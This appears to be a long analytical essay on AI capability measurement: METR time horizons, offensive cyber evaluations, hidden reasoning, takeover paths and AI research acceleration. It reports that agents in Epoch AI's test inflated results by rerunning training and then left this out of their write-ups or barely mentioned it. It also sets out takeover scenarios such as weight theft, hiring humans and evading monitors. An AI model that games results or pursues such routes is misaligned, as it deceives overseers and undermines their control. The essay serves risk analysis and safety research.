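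The protection may instead be temporary. If AI improves equally fast at clean and messy work, a 13- to 70-fold gap amounts to a delay of 11 to 26 months at METR's two recent growth rates. Models' progress at designing evaluations suggests that their judgment is improving, though one task over one year isn't enough evidence to estimate how fast. Developers also have a strong commercial reason to train better judgment, since customers want agents that can handle real work.

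A system might also avoid much of the mess by choosing intermediate goals that it can easily check. Money, computing power and working passwords would help with many plans, and a system can tell immediately whether it has them. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) shows how capable models have become at one such step. Both models broke into Zero Energy, a test network that imitated a well-secured company and whose designers had not planted a way in. AISI had switched off their safeguards against hacking, so the result doesn't apply to the models as the public uses them.

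Defenders can make a clear goal messy by hiding that they have detected an attack. A security team that discovers an intruder can leave the stolen password working and watch what the intruder does. If the intruder were an AI system, checking that the password still worked would indicate success even though its plan had failed. Banks can similarly keep a suspicious account open while they investigate. This kind of deception will work less often if models keep getting better at recognising honeypots.

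A system also has to choose which steps to take, and checking each step doesn't solve that problem. It could collect money and computers for months and still have no workable plan for using them against a government. But it might not need a good plan from the start if its failures went unnoticed and it kept what it had gained. A system's weak judgment therefore protects better against a plan that depends on a few irreversible decisions than against a slow accumulation of resources, in which the system can abandon a bad idea and try another.

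## Which domain's time horizon matters for which danger

A system that can break into Zero Energy may still be unable to persuade an official or connect a cable. METR's time horizons come mainly from software and AI research tasks, so they can be a poor guide to dangers that depend on other kinds of work. To assess those dangers, we would need separate time horizons for hacking, persuasion, physical work and planning that leaves no written trace.

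### Horizons outside software

In July 2025, METR compared time horizons across several domains, relying almost entirely on existing benchmarks that had published scores for many models and some information about how long the tasks take people. It fitted the same kind of curve as before, with a correction for lucky guesses on multiple-choice questions.

Some benchmarks gave only a model's overall percentage, which isn't enough to determine both a horizon and a steepness, so the researchers assumed the average steepness from METR's own tasks and calculated the horizon that would produce that score. When they tried this shortcut on METR's own tasks, the horizons were usually within 25% of those from the full method, and always within a factor of two. Some of the human times were rougher. For one mathematics benchmark, a METR researcher timed himself on 28 questions.

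| Domain | 50% horizon of the best models, early to mid-2025 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Science questions, mathematics contests and programming | 50 to 200 minutes or more | 2–6 months |
| Using a computer through its screen or a web browser | 40 to 100 times shorter | Similar, but about two years behind |
| Driving (Tesla's self-driving software) | Not comparable | About 20 months |
| Answering questions about videos | No meaningful horizon | – |

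METR's software horizons were therefore not unusual for intellectual work. The long delay in computer use is partly due to models' trouble with a simple physical skill, clicking in the right place. They had misclicked in more than 75% of the failed attempts examined for OSWorld, one of the two computer-use benchmarks. But models also did badly on the other benchmark, where they could read a web page's code instead of looking at the screen. *Where's my ten minute AGI?* notes that people typically need about 112 seconds for an OSWorld task and succeed 73% of the time, while the best systems then succeeded a little over 40% of the time. The same systems could quickly find a fact in texts that would take a person days to read.

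AI models have an even shorter horizon on physical work. Thomas Kwa of METR estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5 has a horizon of about two minutes for making coffee in the real world. Claude Opus 4.5, released soon afterwards, had a software horizon of almost five hours, about 145 times as long.

METR counted an hour of driving without a human taking over as success at an hour-long task. The slow growth in Tesla's figures may not represent the whole field, since Waymo is probably far ahead of Tesla. Tesla's figures may also be too high, because drivers switch the software on only where they trust it.

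In some domains, longer tasks are barely harder for AI, so a time horizon means very little. Gemini 1.5 Pro correctly answered 82% of questions about videos under two minutes long and 67% about videos of half an hour to an hour. If that decline continued, the model's horizon would be over 1,000 minutes, but METR doesn't take such figures seriously. It suspects that questions about long videos require no more steps than questions about short ones. Price and success are also unrelated on SWE-Lancer, which is more puzzling because its freelance jobs resemble METR's own tasks. For that benchmark, METR suggests reporting the share of the total pay a model would have earned, rather than a horizon in dollars.

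METR found no domain in which growth was clearly slower than exponential, but it warns that people may tend to build benchmarks in areas where they expect progress soon. Domains in which AI is not improving would then be missing from the comparison.

### Offensive cybersecurity

Hacking matters for more of the dangers from misaligned AI than any other skill. A misaligned system could use it to steal its own weights, take over computers to run on, or get money. Peters (2025), in *AI task length horizons in offensive cybersecurity*, applied METR's method to 552 tasks, ranging from one-second commands to a competition problem that took the first successful team 25 hours. The best models had a 50% horizon of six minutes, and horizons had doubled about every five months.

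Six minutes was about a tenth of the software horizon METR had found. Peters suggests that part of the gap exists because the times for the hardest tasks came from elite competition teams, who are probably much faster than the professionals METR hires. Hacking may also be harder for AI, because one wrong step can ruin an attack without showing what went wrong. The estimate is rough, because Peters, a software engineer working on a hobby project, estimated most of the other times with help from AI and gave each model one attempt per task.

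In 2026, Lyptus Research repeated the exercise with 291 tasks and ten professional security experts. According to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*, the best models could do tasks that take experts about three hours. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* uses a stricter standard, success 80% of the time, and reports a horizon of 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5. AISI timed experts on over a third of its tasks and used expert estimates for the rest.

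| Study | Horizon | Success rate | Limit per task | Recent doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peters, 2025 | 6 minutes | 50% | 15 or 25 actions on the competition problems | 5 months |
| Lyptus Research, 2026 | About 3 hours | 50% | 2 million tokens | 5.7 months |
| AISI, 2026 | 16 minutes (Claude Sonnet 4.5) | 80% | 2.5 million tokens | 4.7 months |

The table's limits on tokens, the word fragments in which models read and write, strongly affect the measured time horizons. When Lyptus Research allowed GPT-5.3 Codex ten million tokens instead of two million, its horizon rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours. At a doubling time of 5.7 months, that increase is equivalent to ten months of progress. A real attacker could probably afford the larger budget, since AISI found that runs with a limit of 50 million tokens cost around $10 on average.

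AISI keeps its low limit so that it can compare models over time. Without the limit, success rates are so high that AISI can't calculate a horizon. Even with it, Claude Mythos Preview succeeded every time on all six tasks of eight hours or more, the longest of which takes an expert 12 hours. Both Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were well above AISI's earlier trend, but the tasks are too short to measure how far above.

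AISI also tests models on cyber ranges, simulated networks that a model has to attack from start to finish. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes one range, The Last Ones, which has 32 steps leading to the theft of data from a protected database. A newer version of Mythos Preview completed the range in six of ten attempts. If all 32 steps were equally hard and any failure were final, a 60% success rate would require a model to get each step right 98.4% of the time. Models can recover from some failures, so the true rate per step is probably lower.

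The Last Ones imitates a small, weakly defended network. By contrast, Zero Energy has stronger security controls, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports the results in detail:

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
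| GPT-6 Astra | All 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | All 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

These are running times, so they can't be compared with a time horizon. The success rates are more informative. After twelve successes in a row, we can be 95% confident that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeds on this network at least 78% of the time. However, Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that no security team was trying to stop the model and that a setup error gave it a head start. Even the fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes, so a company that noticed the intrusion would have had hours to respond.

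Results on real products are more mixed. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes tests in which models looked for unknown flaws in real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra succeeded at 63% of the challenges rated easy, 30% of the medium ones, 39% of the hard ones and none of the elite ones. It did better on the hard challenges than on the medium ones, so the ratings don't match what is difficult for the model, a problem that also affects task length.

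A single horizon for hacking also combines different skills. An attacker has to find a weakness and then write a program that exploits it. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* combined about fifteen benchmarks and found Mythos Preview around seven months ahead of the trend, but those benchmarks mostly measure the ability to write exploits. A model that excelled at writing exploits but couldn't find new weaknesses would be limited to those other people had already found.

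### Reasoning without written steps

Monitors can catch a long covert plan partly because models write out their reasoning on hard problems in a chain of thought. A model that could plan without writing anything down would be much harder to catch.

In *Measuring no CoT math time horizon (single forward pass)*, Greenblatt adapts METR's method to test models on easy math problems that they must answer immediately, with no written reasoning. A model estimated how long people would need for each problem, so all the horizons could be too long or too short. Greenblatt considers reasoning that people can't see a key risk factor for scheming, in which a model pretends to be aligned while it pursues other aims.

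Even a short horizon for unwritten reasoning would be enough for some dangers. A model that could do three minutes' worth of human thinking without writing might recognise a test or decide to lie, since both take a person seconds or minutes. But the hidden network in the replication example takes an engineer 80 hours, which is 1,600 times as long. To plan that, the model would have to write down most of its reasoning or split the plan into many unwritten steps, each starting from notes that look innocent to a monitor. It is also unclear whether skill at quick mathematics carries over to planning.

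*No Global Plan in Chain-of-Thought* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) examined models' internal states for signs that they had planned their reasoning before writing it. Earlier work had found some planning of this kind, but this paper found that models mostly move from one step to the next without a precise plan for the whole. This is mildly reassuring about long hidden plans in the models it studied. But a misaligned model may not need a precise plan in advance if it has a stable aim and can work out each step when it gets there.

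A model's design also limits how much reasoning it can do without writing. Redwood Research's *An operationalization of opaque serial depth* builds on a measure proposed by researchers at Google DeepMind. The measure is the length of the longest chain of calculations, each depending on the last, that a model can do without passing through something people can read, such as text. Calculating it doesn't require timing people on tasks. It depends on what a design allows rather than what a model has learned to do, so it could provide a warning before a company trains a model with a new design. Redwood Research wants companies to disclose how much hidden reasoning their designs allow, because some design changes could make written reasoning much less useful for monitoring.

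### Persuasion, strategy and physical work

There is less evidence about other skills that a takeover might require. METR's comparison included no benchmark for persuasion or for political or military strategy. METR notes that the benchmarks mostly leave out the key skills of managers and nurses, the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States.

Human working time may be the wrong unit for measuring persuasion. A long conversation isn't necessarily harder than a short one, just as a long video isn't necessarily harder to answer questions about. Convincing a friend to lend you a book and convincing a guard to open a door could both take five minutes, though the guard is probably harder to convince. It would be more useful to measure the share of people a system can convince, given their position and their reasons to refuse.

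Strategy has a similar problem, because the result depends on the opponent. METR cites a suggestion that chess programs plausibly have time horizons of years. A program first beat the best human chess player in 1997, but programs didn't beat top players at Go until 2016 or at poker until 2017 to 2019. If skill doesn't transfer easily between these games, a long horizon in one is very weak evidence about conflicts between a company and its own AI system.

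Kwa's coffee estimate and the driving data both concern physical work in the real world, but they come from very different machines, so they don't establish a common time horizon or growth rate for robots.

### The weakest link

Most serious scenarios require several of these skills, and the simplest way to combine them is to assume that the weakest one limits what the system can do. If a plan needs both hacking and physical work, a system that can't do the physical work can't carry out the plan, however good it is at hacking. METR reasons similarly about automation, saying that its date will likely depend on progress in the last skills to be automated.

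To run on computers that nobody else knows about, a misaligned system would have to steal its weights from its developer, raise money for a building and servers, and install the servers. The task lengths and horizons below are invented, except for the two-minute physical horizon, which is Kwa's estimate for making coffee. The last column assumes that the odds of success equal the horizon divided by the length of the task.

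| Part of the plan | Longest indivisible task | Horizon | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steal the weights | 20 hours | 20 hours | 50% |
| Raise the money | 10 hours | 20 hours | 67% |
| Install the servers | 8 hours | 2 minutes | 0.4% |

If the three parts are independent, the chance that all of them succeed is

0.5 × 0.67 × 0.004 ≈ 0.0014

or about one in 700. The curve is unreliable so far from the horizon, but the physical work is clearly the obstacle.

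The difficulty of each part depends on how the horizon compares with the length of the task, so the rule sometimes stated as "the shortest horizon governs" isn't quite right. If the servers were already installed and the system only had to press a switch, which takes a minute, its chance of succeeding at that part would be 67%. Stealing the weights would then be the hardest part, even though the physical horizon would still be the shortest of the three.

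Under the weakest-link rule, the plan becomes feasible only once the physical horizon has grown from two minutes to about eight hours, a 240-fold increase, or nearly eight doublings. This would take almost three years at the rate METR's software horizons have grown since 2023, and about 13 years at the rate for Tesla's driving software.

### Ways around a missing skill

But the system doesn't have to install the servers itself. People install servers for a living, and they will do it for anyone who pays. Finding a firm, agreeing on the work and sending the money might take a person two hours. If the system had an eight-hour horizon for this sort of office work, it would succeed 80% of the time, and the chance for the whole plan would become

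0.5 × 0.67 × 0.8 ≈ 0.27

This is almost 200 times the earlier figure, although the system is no better at physical work than before. If it could also steal the money in the same break-in, it wouldn't have to earn any, and the chance would rise to 40%. Under this substitution rule, a system that is strong in one domain can make up for its weaknesses in the others by buying what it lacks, stealing it or persuading people to provide it.

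Zhou and Freeman's replicator would run on hijacked devices, so better hacking replaces the skills needed to open and pay for a cloud account.

Substituting hired people for a robot risks exposing the plan. The installers might ask who owns the building, or the bank might freeze the payment. If the plan were exposed a quarter of the time, the chance of success in the example would fall from 27% to 20%. That is still far above the one in 700 chance with a robot that has very limited physical skills, so hiring people would be worse only if exposure were very likely.

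Some kinds of help are also much harder to buy than ordinary labour. A firm that installs servers every day has no reason to be suspicious of another such job, but soldiers would have good reason to be suspicious if asked to seize a government building. A system that depends on hired people is vulnerable as long as they can stop working for it. To survive without human cooperation, it would need machines that could maintain power stations and make replacement chips, so what it could do would again depend on its physical skills.

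The weakest-link rule is therefore better for estimating what a system could do without human help, and the substitution rule is better for estimating what it could do while people still unknowingly help it. People could easily be giving such help in the early stages of a takeover. Anyone who argues that a model is safe because it lacks a skill, such as the ability to do physical work, has to show that it couldn't get someone else to do that work. Banks and cloud companies can strengthen this argument by checking who their customers are, though this doesn't change any model's time horizon.

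## AI research tasks and the self-improvement route to takeover

A misaligned system that lacks a skill needed for takeover could also help build a successor that has it. If companies use AI agents to do AI research, progress may speed up, and the better agents that result may speed it up further. Researchers call this recursive self-improvement. After a few rounds, systems might be good at everything a takeover requires, including strategy and persuasion, which today's systems are bad at. If one of them were misaligned and its developers didn't notice, it could attempt a takeover, which no current system can do.

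The self-improvement route avoids many of the obstacles that a covert plan faces. Agents do AI research openly, on computers that the company provides, and human researchers divide up the work and correct the agents' mistakes. Agents that can only handle tasks of a few hours might therefore speed up a project that lasts for years, so the ability to complete two-day tasks in AI research could be more dangerous than the ability to complete two-month tasks in accounting.

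Developers can produce a misaligned successor by accident, even if the agents that do the research are aligned. Misaligned agents might also report that an unsafe successor is safe. However, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a September report on the company's use of its own agents, argues that automated researchers could help solve alignment. Whether they would do so in time depends on whether safety research speeds up as much as other AI research. Models may help less with safety research if it depends more on judgment, since the best model in the TASTE experiment was barely distinguishable from guessing when it compared safety proposals.

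### Turning task lengths into dates

METR created RE-Bench in 2024 to compare AI agents with experts at AI research engineering. One of its seven problems is to speed up a program that fine-tunes a language model. With two hours per problem, the best agents of the time scored about four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts were slightly ahead. With a total of 32 hours, spread over several attempts, the experts scored twice as high as the agents. The experts gained more from extra time, which fits the idea that long tasks were the agents' main weakness.

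The AI Futures Project uses time horizons to forecast when AI will automate AI research. The first milestone in its AI Futures Model is the "automated coder", an AI so useful that a leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) explains that the forecasters choose the time horizon that an automated coder would need. They use it to set the required "effective compute", which is training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. The model then estimates when a company will have that much.

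Nobody knows what horizon an automated coder would need. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reports that Kokotajlo lowered the required 80% horizon from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6 was so impressive, and shortened the estimated doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. Together with new data from METR, these changes moved Kokotajlo's median date for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028.

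A simplified calculation shows which assumptions matter most. Opus 4.6 had an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes in February 2026, so the horizon would have to double about 10.7 times to reach a working year of 2,000 hours. Suppose the first doubling takes four months.

| Time needed for each further doubling | Date of a one-year horizon |
|---|---|
| 10% less than for the one before | May 2028 |
| The same | September 2029 |
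| 10% more than for the one before | January 2032 |

If each doubling takes the same time, requiring a three-year horizon instead of a one-year horizon delays the date by only about six months. Whether doublings get faster or slower matters much more. In the first row, the horizon would become infinite by mid-2029, because the doubling times never add up to more than 40 months, however many doublings there are.

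Thomas Kwa of METR thinks there is a good argument that AGI would have an infinite time horizon. If so, growth in the horizon must eventually become faster than exponential, but there is little data on when or how sharply that would happen. Kwa notes that changing the parameter that describes this in the AI Futures Model can move its forecast for the first automated coder from 2028 to 2050.

By August 2026, Lifland and colleagues preferred a different starting point, coding uplift, which is how many times faster engineers work with AI than without it. They weren't sure that any finite horizon corresponds to an automated coder, but thought the uplift it would provide was less uncertain. Their simplest version assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially. Kokotajlo put current uplift at 2, the doubling time at 5 months and the uplift from an automated coder at 20. Uplift minus one then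 has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes

5 × log₂(19) ≈ 21 months

and gives May 2028. Current uplift is itself uncertain. METR's experiments had found 1.04 to 1.2, probably an underestimate, while staff at Anthropic reported 4. Starting from 1.2 would give May 2029, and starting from 4 would give September 2027.

### Why a horizon is not a speed-up

An agent's horizon doesn't tell us the uplift it provides. To convert one into the other, METR would need to know how much time people spend prompting agents, waiting for them, checking their work and writing code by hand. Suppose that a task takes a person T hours, that working with the agent takes a hours of the person's time, and that the person redoes the work by hand if the agent fails. If the agent succeeds with probability p, the uplift is

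T / (a + (1 − p)T)

One example is a four-hour task that requires 15 minutes of prompting, 30 minutes of waiting and 45 minutes of checking. The table uses a success curve with a steepness of 0.6, like that of Opus 4.6.

| Agent's 50% horizon | Chance of success | Average time with the agent | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 hours | 50% | 3.5 hours | 1.1 |
| 8 hours | 60% | 3.1 hours | 1.3 |
| 32 hours | 78% | 2.4 hours | 1.7 |
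| Never fails | 100% | 1.5 hours | 2.7 |

Making the horizon eight times longer raises the uplift by only about half. Even an agent that never fails can't raise it above 2.7 if the person spends an hour and a half on each task. If the person does other work while the agent runs, the limit rises to 4. If they also stop checking, it rises to 16. A company that wants faster research therefore has a strong incentive to check less, which would make it easier for a misaligned agent to sabotage the work.

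AI can even slow people down. METR ran an experiment from February to June 2025, when the leading models had horizons of about one to two hours. Experienced open-source developers took about 20% longer on their tasks when they could use AI tools (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026, *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*).

METR started a second experiment in August 2025, but more and more developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. The people who benefit most from AI were probably the most likely to refuse, so the experiment would underestimate how much AI speeds up work. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which may have changed who signed up. Some developers ran several agents at once, which made it hard to measure how long each task took.

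METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot that avoids these refusals by giving everyone AI. METR randomly assigned people to either Opus 4.6 or Claude Fable 5, a newer model, and gave them eight hours of active working time to make a fine-tuning program run faster. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. This figure compares the two models, so it doesn't show how much faster either group worked than people without AI. It also comes from a single task with a clear score, the kind of work agents do best.

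### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Making researchers faster doesn't speed up AI progress by the same factor, because they also need computers for their experiments. METR therefore tried to measure the pace of AI progress. From August to October 2026, a small team spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, studying internal data and interviewing about fifteen employees. The team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

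The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the details:

| Measure | Pace since October 2025, relative to before |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 times |
| 95% confidence interval | 1.5 to 2.8 times |
| Range under other ways of analysing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
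| Estimate with models from all developers | 1.4 times |

METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that METR was confident faster growth in training compute was not the cause. But METR thought other factors had probably influenced the first part of the acceleration, in late 2025. It could not observe how fast Anthropic would have progressed without AI.

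The evidence that AI progress is accelerating depends heavily on unreleased models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, says that the public models alone would fit a one-time jump at Claude Mythos, with the same rate of progress before and after. Anthropic's internal models don't fit that account. METR's published time horizons can't settle the question because they leave out most of these models.

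Readers also have to take much of the conclusion on trust. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other AI developers move faster. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. The redacted material may well support METR's estimate, but outsiders can't use it to choose between 1.4 and 1.9.

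That choice matters because a doubled pace of progress could cross the automation threshold in Anthropic's safety policy. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that this "dramatic acceleration" requires Anthropic to observe or expect progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI's contribution must be a plausible cause. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. Anthropic said in its stock market filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

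In a document published in August, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version, and that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators. In a separate *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

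The measurement isn't precise enough to show whether the factor is above or below two, because the confidence interval extends well to either side. The result also depends on how the threshold is defined. If only AI's share of the acceleration counted, the factor would be about 1.7 and Anthropic would not have crossed the threshold. On Cotra's reading, overall progress has to double and AI only has to be a plausible cause.

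### From doubled progress to a tenfold uplift

Cotra argues that if AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up researchers by much more than a factor of two. Progress comes from better algorithms and from more training compute. If a share s of past progress came from algorithms, and training compute keeps growing at the old rate, then algorithms have to improve

(1 + s) / s

times as fast for overall progress to double. This is 3 if s is a half and 2.5 if s is two thirds, the same range that Cotra considers reasonable.

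Researchers also need compute to test their ideas. Cotra assumes that labour and compute are equally important, so that algorithms improve with the square root of labour if compute is fixed. To allow for uncertainty about how much of the speed-up comes from AI, Cotra widens the factor for algorithms to between 2 and 3. Squaring this factor gives a labour uplift of 4 to 9. Researchers use up the easiest ideas sooner when they work faster, so the uplift has to keep growing to sustain the new pace. Cotra's final guess is an uplift of about 10.

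The result is sensitive to the assumed importance of labour relative to compute. For algorithms to improve 2.5 times as fast, the labour uplift has to be about 6 if labour and compute are equally important, about 4 if labour is twice as important as compute, and about 16 if it is half as important.

Anthropic's staff informally report an uplift of about 12, which is close to Cotra's guess. But such surveys are weak evidence. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and found that the report's staff survey provided little information about the overall risk. The sample was small, the questions were too coarse, and METR's earlier research had shown how hard it is to get accurate answers to such questions.

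A survey at OpenAI suggests a much smaller effect. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), the survey asked 101 people how much of their team they would give up to have the best agents for three months. The median answer was 40%. If the remaining 60% of the team could do everyone's work with the agents' help, the uplift would be a factor of about 1.7. The 40% figure is also a guess by people who didn't have to make the trade, and it comes from a different company.

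If the uplift is 10, researchers have six minutes to prompt, think and check for each hour of work they used to do, so they could hardly read everything the agents produce. The more AI speeds up research, the more a company has to rely on automated monitoring to catch a misaligned agent.

### The forecasts of November 2026

Five days after METR published its assessment, the AI Futures Project brought its forecasts forward. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) interpreted METR's figures as a 1.7-fold speedup in progress due to AI. In August, even the group's most aggressive forecast had put the chance of a speedup that large by November at less than 4%.

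The group now forecasts a further milestone, the "superhuman AI researcher". A company would prefer having such a system alone to having a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. In August, Kokotajlo gave it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. By November, everyone in the group thought it would probably arrive in 2027, if companies didn't deliberately slow down. They also gave a 35–65% chance that, before 2028, AI would outperform top experts at virtually all tasks.

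None of the update's five simpler methods extrapolates a time horizon. One extrapolates the share of research tasks that Anthropic has automated and gives late 2027, while another extrapolates staff-reported uplift and gives mid-2028. The full AI Futures Model, restricted to scenarios that match METR's estimate, gives a median of February 2027.

The group is therefore relying on a model whose forecasts METR's report had just contradicted. The group considered several reasons why the model had been wrong but reached no strong conclusions. METR's report was also the biggest influence on the new dates, so those dates depend heavily on evidence that Anthropic redacted. If the true acceleration due to AI were 1.3 instead of 1.7, much of the case for moving the forecasts would disappear.

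Lifland and colleagues think that companies are not on track to align a superhuman AI researcher, and that using a misaligned one for recursive self-improvement would be extremely bad. They want the industry to pause or slow down first.

### What agents finish at OpenAI

OpenAI uses task length to measure success in its own research. In September, it said it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set priorities and decide which results to pursue. OpenAI's next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

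According to The Rundown AI, OpenAI published estimates in November of how often its agents completed delegated research tasks without human intervention. The last row below comes from fitting METR's success curve to the midpoint of each range.

| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | About 50 minutes | About 2.2 hours |

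The curve is fitted to only two points, but it implies a horizon about a twelfth of the 27 hours that METR measured for the best public models in November. OpenAI's researchers delegate real work, which is messier than METR's tasks, and they know their own projects better than METR's contractors do, so an hour of their time may represent more work than an hour of a contractor's. The growth rates are more similar, with the implied horizon doubling about every five months and METR's every 131 days, although part of the increase at OpenAI may come from researchers getting better at choosing what to delegate.

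On the same curve, October's agents have about a 17% chance of completing a three-day task unaided. This is compatible with OpenAI's claim about the research intern, because the definition covers only well-defined tasks, allows human direction and doesn't specify how often the system has to succeed. But a phrase like "tasks of a few days" means little without a success rate.

An average horizon for AI research also hides large differences between kinds of work. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run and serve finished models.

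OpenAI's figures on how much its agents run are weaker evidence of a speed-up. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says Its Team Relies on AI Coding Agents* reports that by mid-August, agents worked 3.1 eight-hour days for every human workday. By October, according to The Rundown AI, the figure was 5.7 per researcher. Time spent on unnecessary experiments would also raise this figure, and some researchers complained about "AI slop". OpenAI doesn't expect overall progress to rise as fast as its usage metrics.

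### A test of inventing a new training method

Epoch AI tested whether agents could do a whole research project, starting from the idea (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). It gave Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 hours each on graphics processors and asked them to invent a better way of training a language model after its initial training. It compared their results with a method in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes, taken from a recent paper that neither Fable 5 nor GPT-5.6 Sol had seen.

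Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain on a generous count, but it made training much slower. Correcting for the slowdown reduced the figure to 15%, and even that improvement seems to have come from copying older methods. Fable 5's method didn't help at all.

Both models made their results look better by repeating nearly identical training runs until random variation produced a good score. Their private reasoning showed that they knew this would inflate the scores. Fable 5's write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol's left them out.

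For takeover risk, these misleading write-ups may be more important than the poor scores. Owen and Bye can't tell how much of this was deliberate cheating rather than confusion. Either way, people had to check every result, which reduces the uplift from using the agents. If an agent wrote a similarly misleading report after testing its successor's safety, developers could rely on it and deploy a misaligned system.

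GPT-6 Astra, a newer model, had apparently memorised details of the paper and based its own method on part of it. It scored highest of the models tested but still scored below the original, so agents have trouble both thinking of research ideas and carrying them out.

These failures are compatible with faster progress at Anthropic, because a company can speed up research by automating engineering and experiments while people supply the main ideas. Bot Mutiny reports METR's view that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training. Epoch AI's test also covers only one invention and excludes the companies' internal models. Researchers at OpenAI credited people with the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, but said that its coding agent had helped to generate key insights for GPT-6.2 Astra.

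### Which measure gives the better warning

For the self-improvement route, the measured pace of progress is a better gauge of how close the danger is than task length. It reflects the time people spend prompting and checking, the weak judgment of agents and the shortage of compute for experiments, and it doesn't require guessing which horizon an automated coder needs. In early 2025, an hour-long horizon coincided with a 20% slowdown, so a longer horizon doesn't guarantee faster research.

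However, measuring a speed-up takes time. METR's estimate compares a year of progress with the 19 months before it, so much of the acceleration had already happened by the time METR could report it. The estimate also surprised many people who follow the subject closely. According to Mowshowitz, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026.

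Time horizons can give an earlier sign, since evaluators can test a model as soon as they get access to it. The most useful early measure may combine the two approaches by recording how often agents finish real research tasks of each length without help, as OpenAI's success rates do. Anthropic publishes a similar measure. According to The Rundown AI, Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February, with tasks weighted by the time people would need to do them. "Leading" means completing most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision, and the figures rely partly on Claude's own ratings.

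Such figures would be more convincing if companies tracked the same mix of tasks over time and let outsiders check which attempts succeeded. METR can publish a public model's time horizon without permission, but it needed Anthropic's cooperation to measure the company's speed-up, and Anthropic decided how much of the evidence METR could publish.

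## Whether skill at long tasks brings goals of its own

Time horizons and measured speed-ups describe what AI systems can do, not what they will try to do. Some researchers think, however, that a system that is good at long tasks will also tend to have goals and pursue them stubbornly. If so, a rising time horizon is evidence about motives as well as ability.

### Soares's argument

Some people noticed that language models didn't seem to want much, and asked when those who had predicted goal-driven AI would change their minds. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies AI risk, replied in *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things* (2023) that the models were also bad at long tasks, such as large and novel engineering projects, and that the two observations were "more-or-less the same fact".

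The argument starts from the fact that long tasks in the real world run into surprises, and nobody can plan for all of them. If each of 20 experiments could come out in three ways, a complete plan would need about 3.5 billion branches, so a researcher has to look at each result before deciding what to do next. The researcher also has to keep returning to the same aim, because someone who changes aims after every setback will rarely achieve the original one.

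Soares then defines wanting by behaviour, whatever happens inside the system. A system "wants" an outcome if it brings it about from many starting points and despite many kinds of obstacle. A chess program wants checkmate because it gets there however its opponent plays. People wouldn't say that an ordinary blender wants to blend apples, but they might if it spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry and filled itself with apples. By this definition, any system that reliably completes long, unpredictable tasks wants to complete them.

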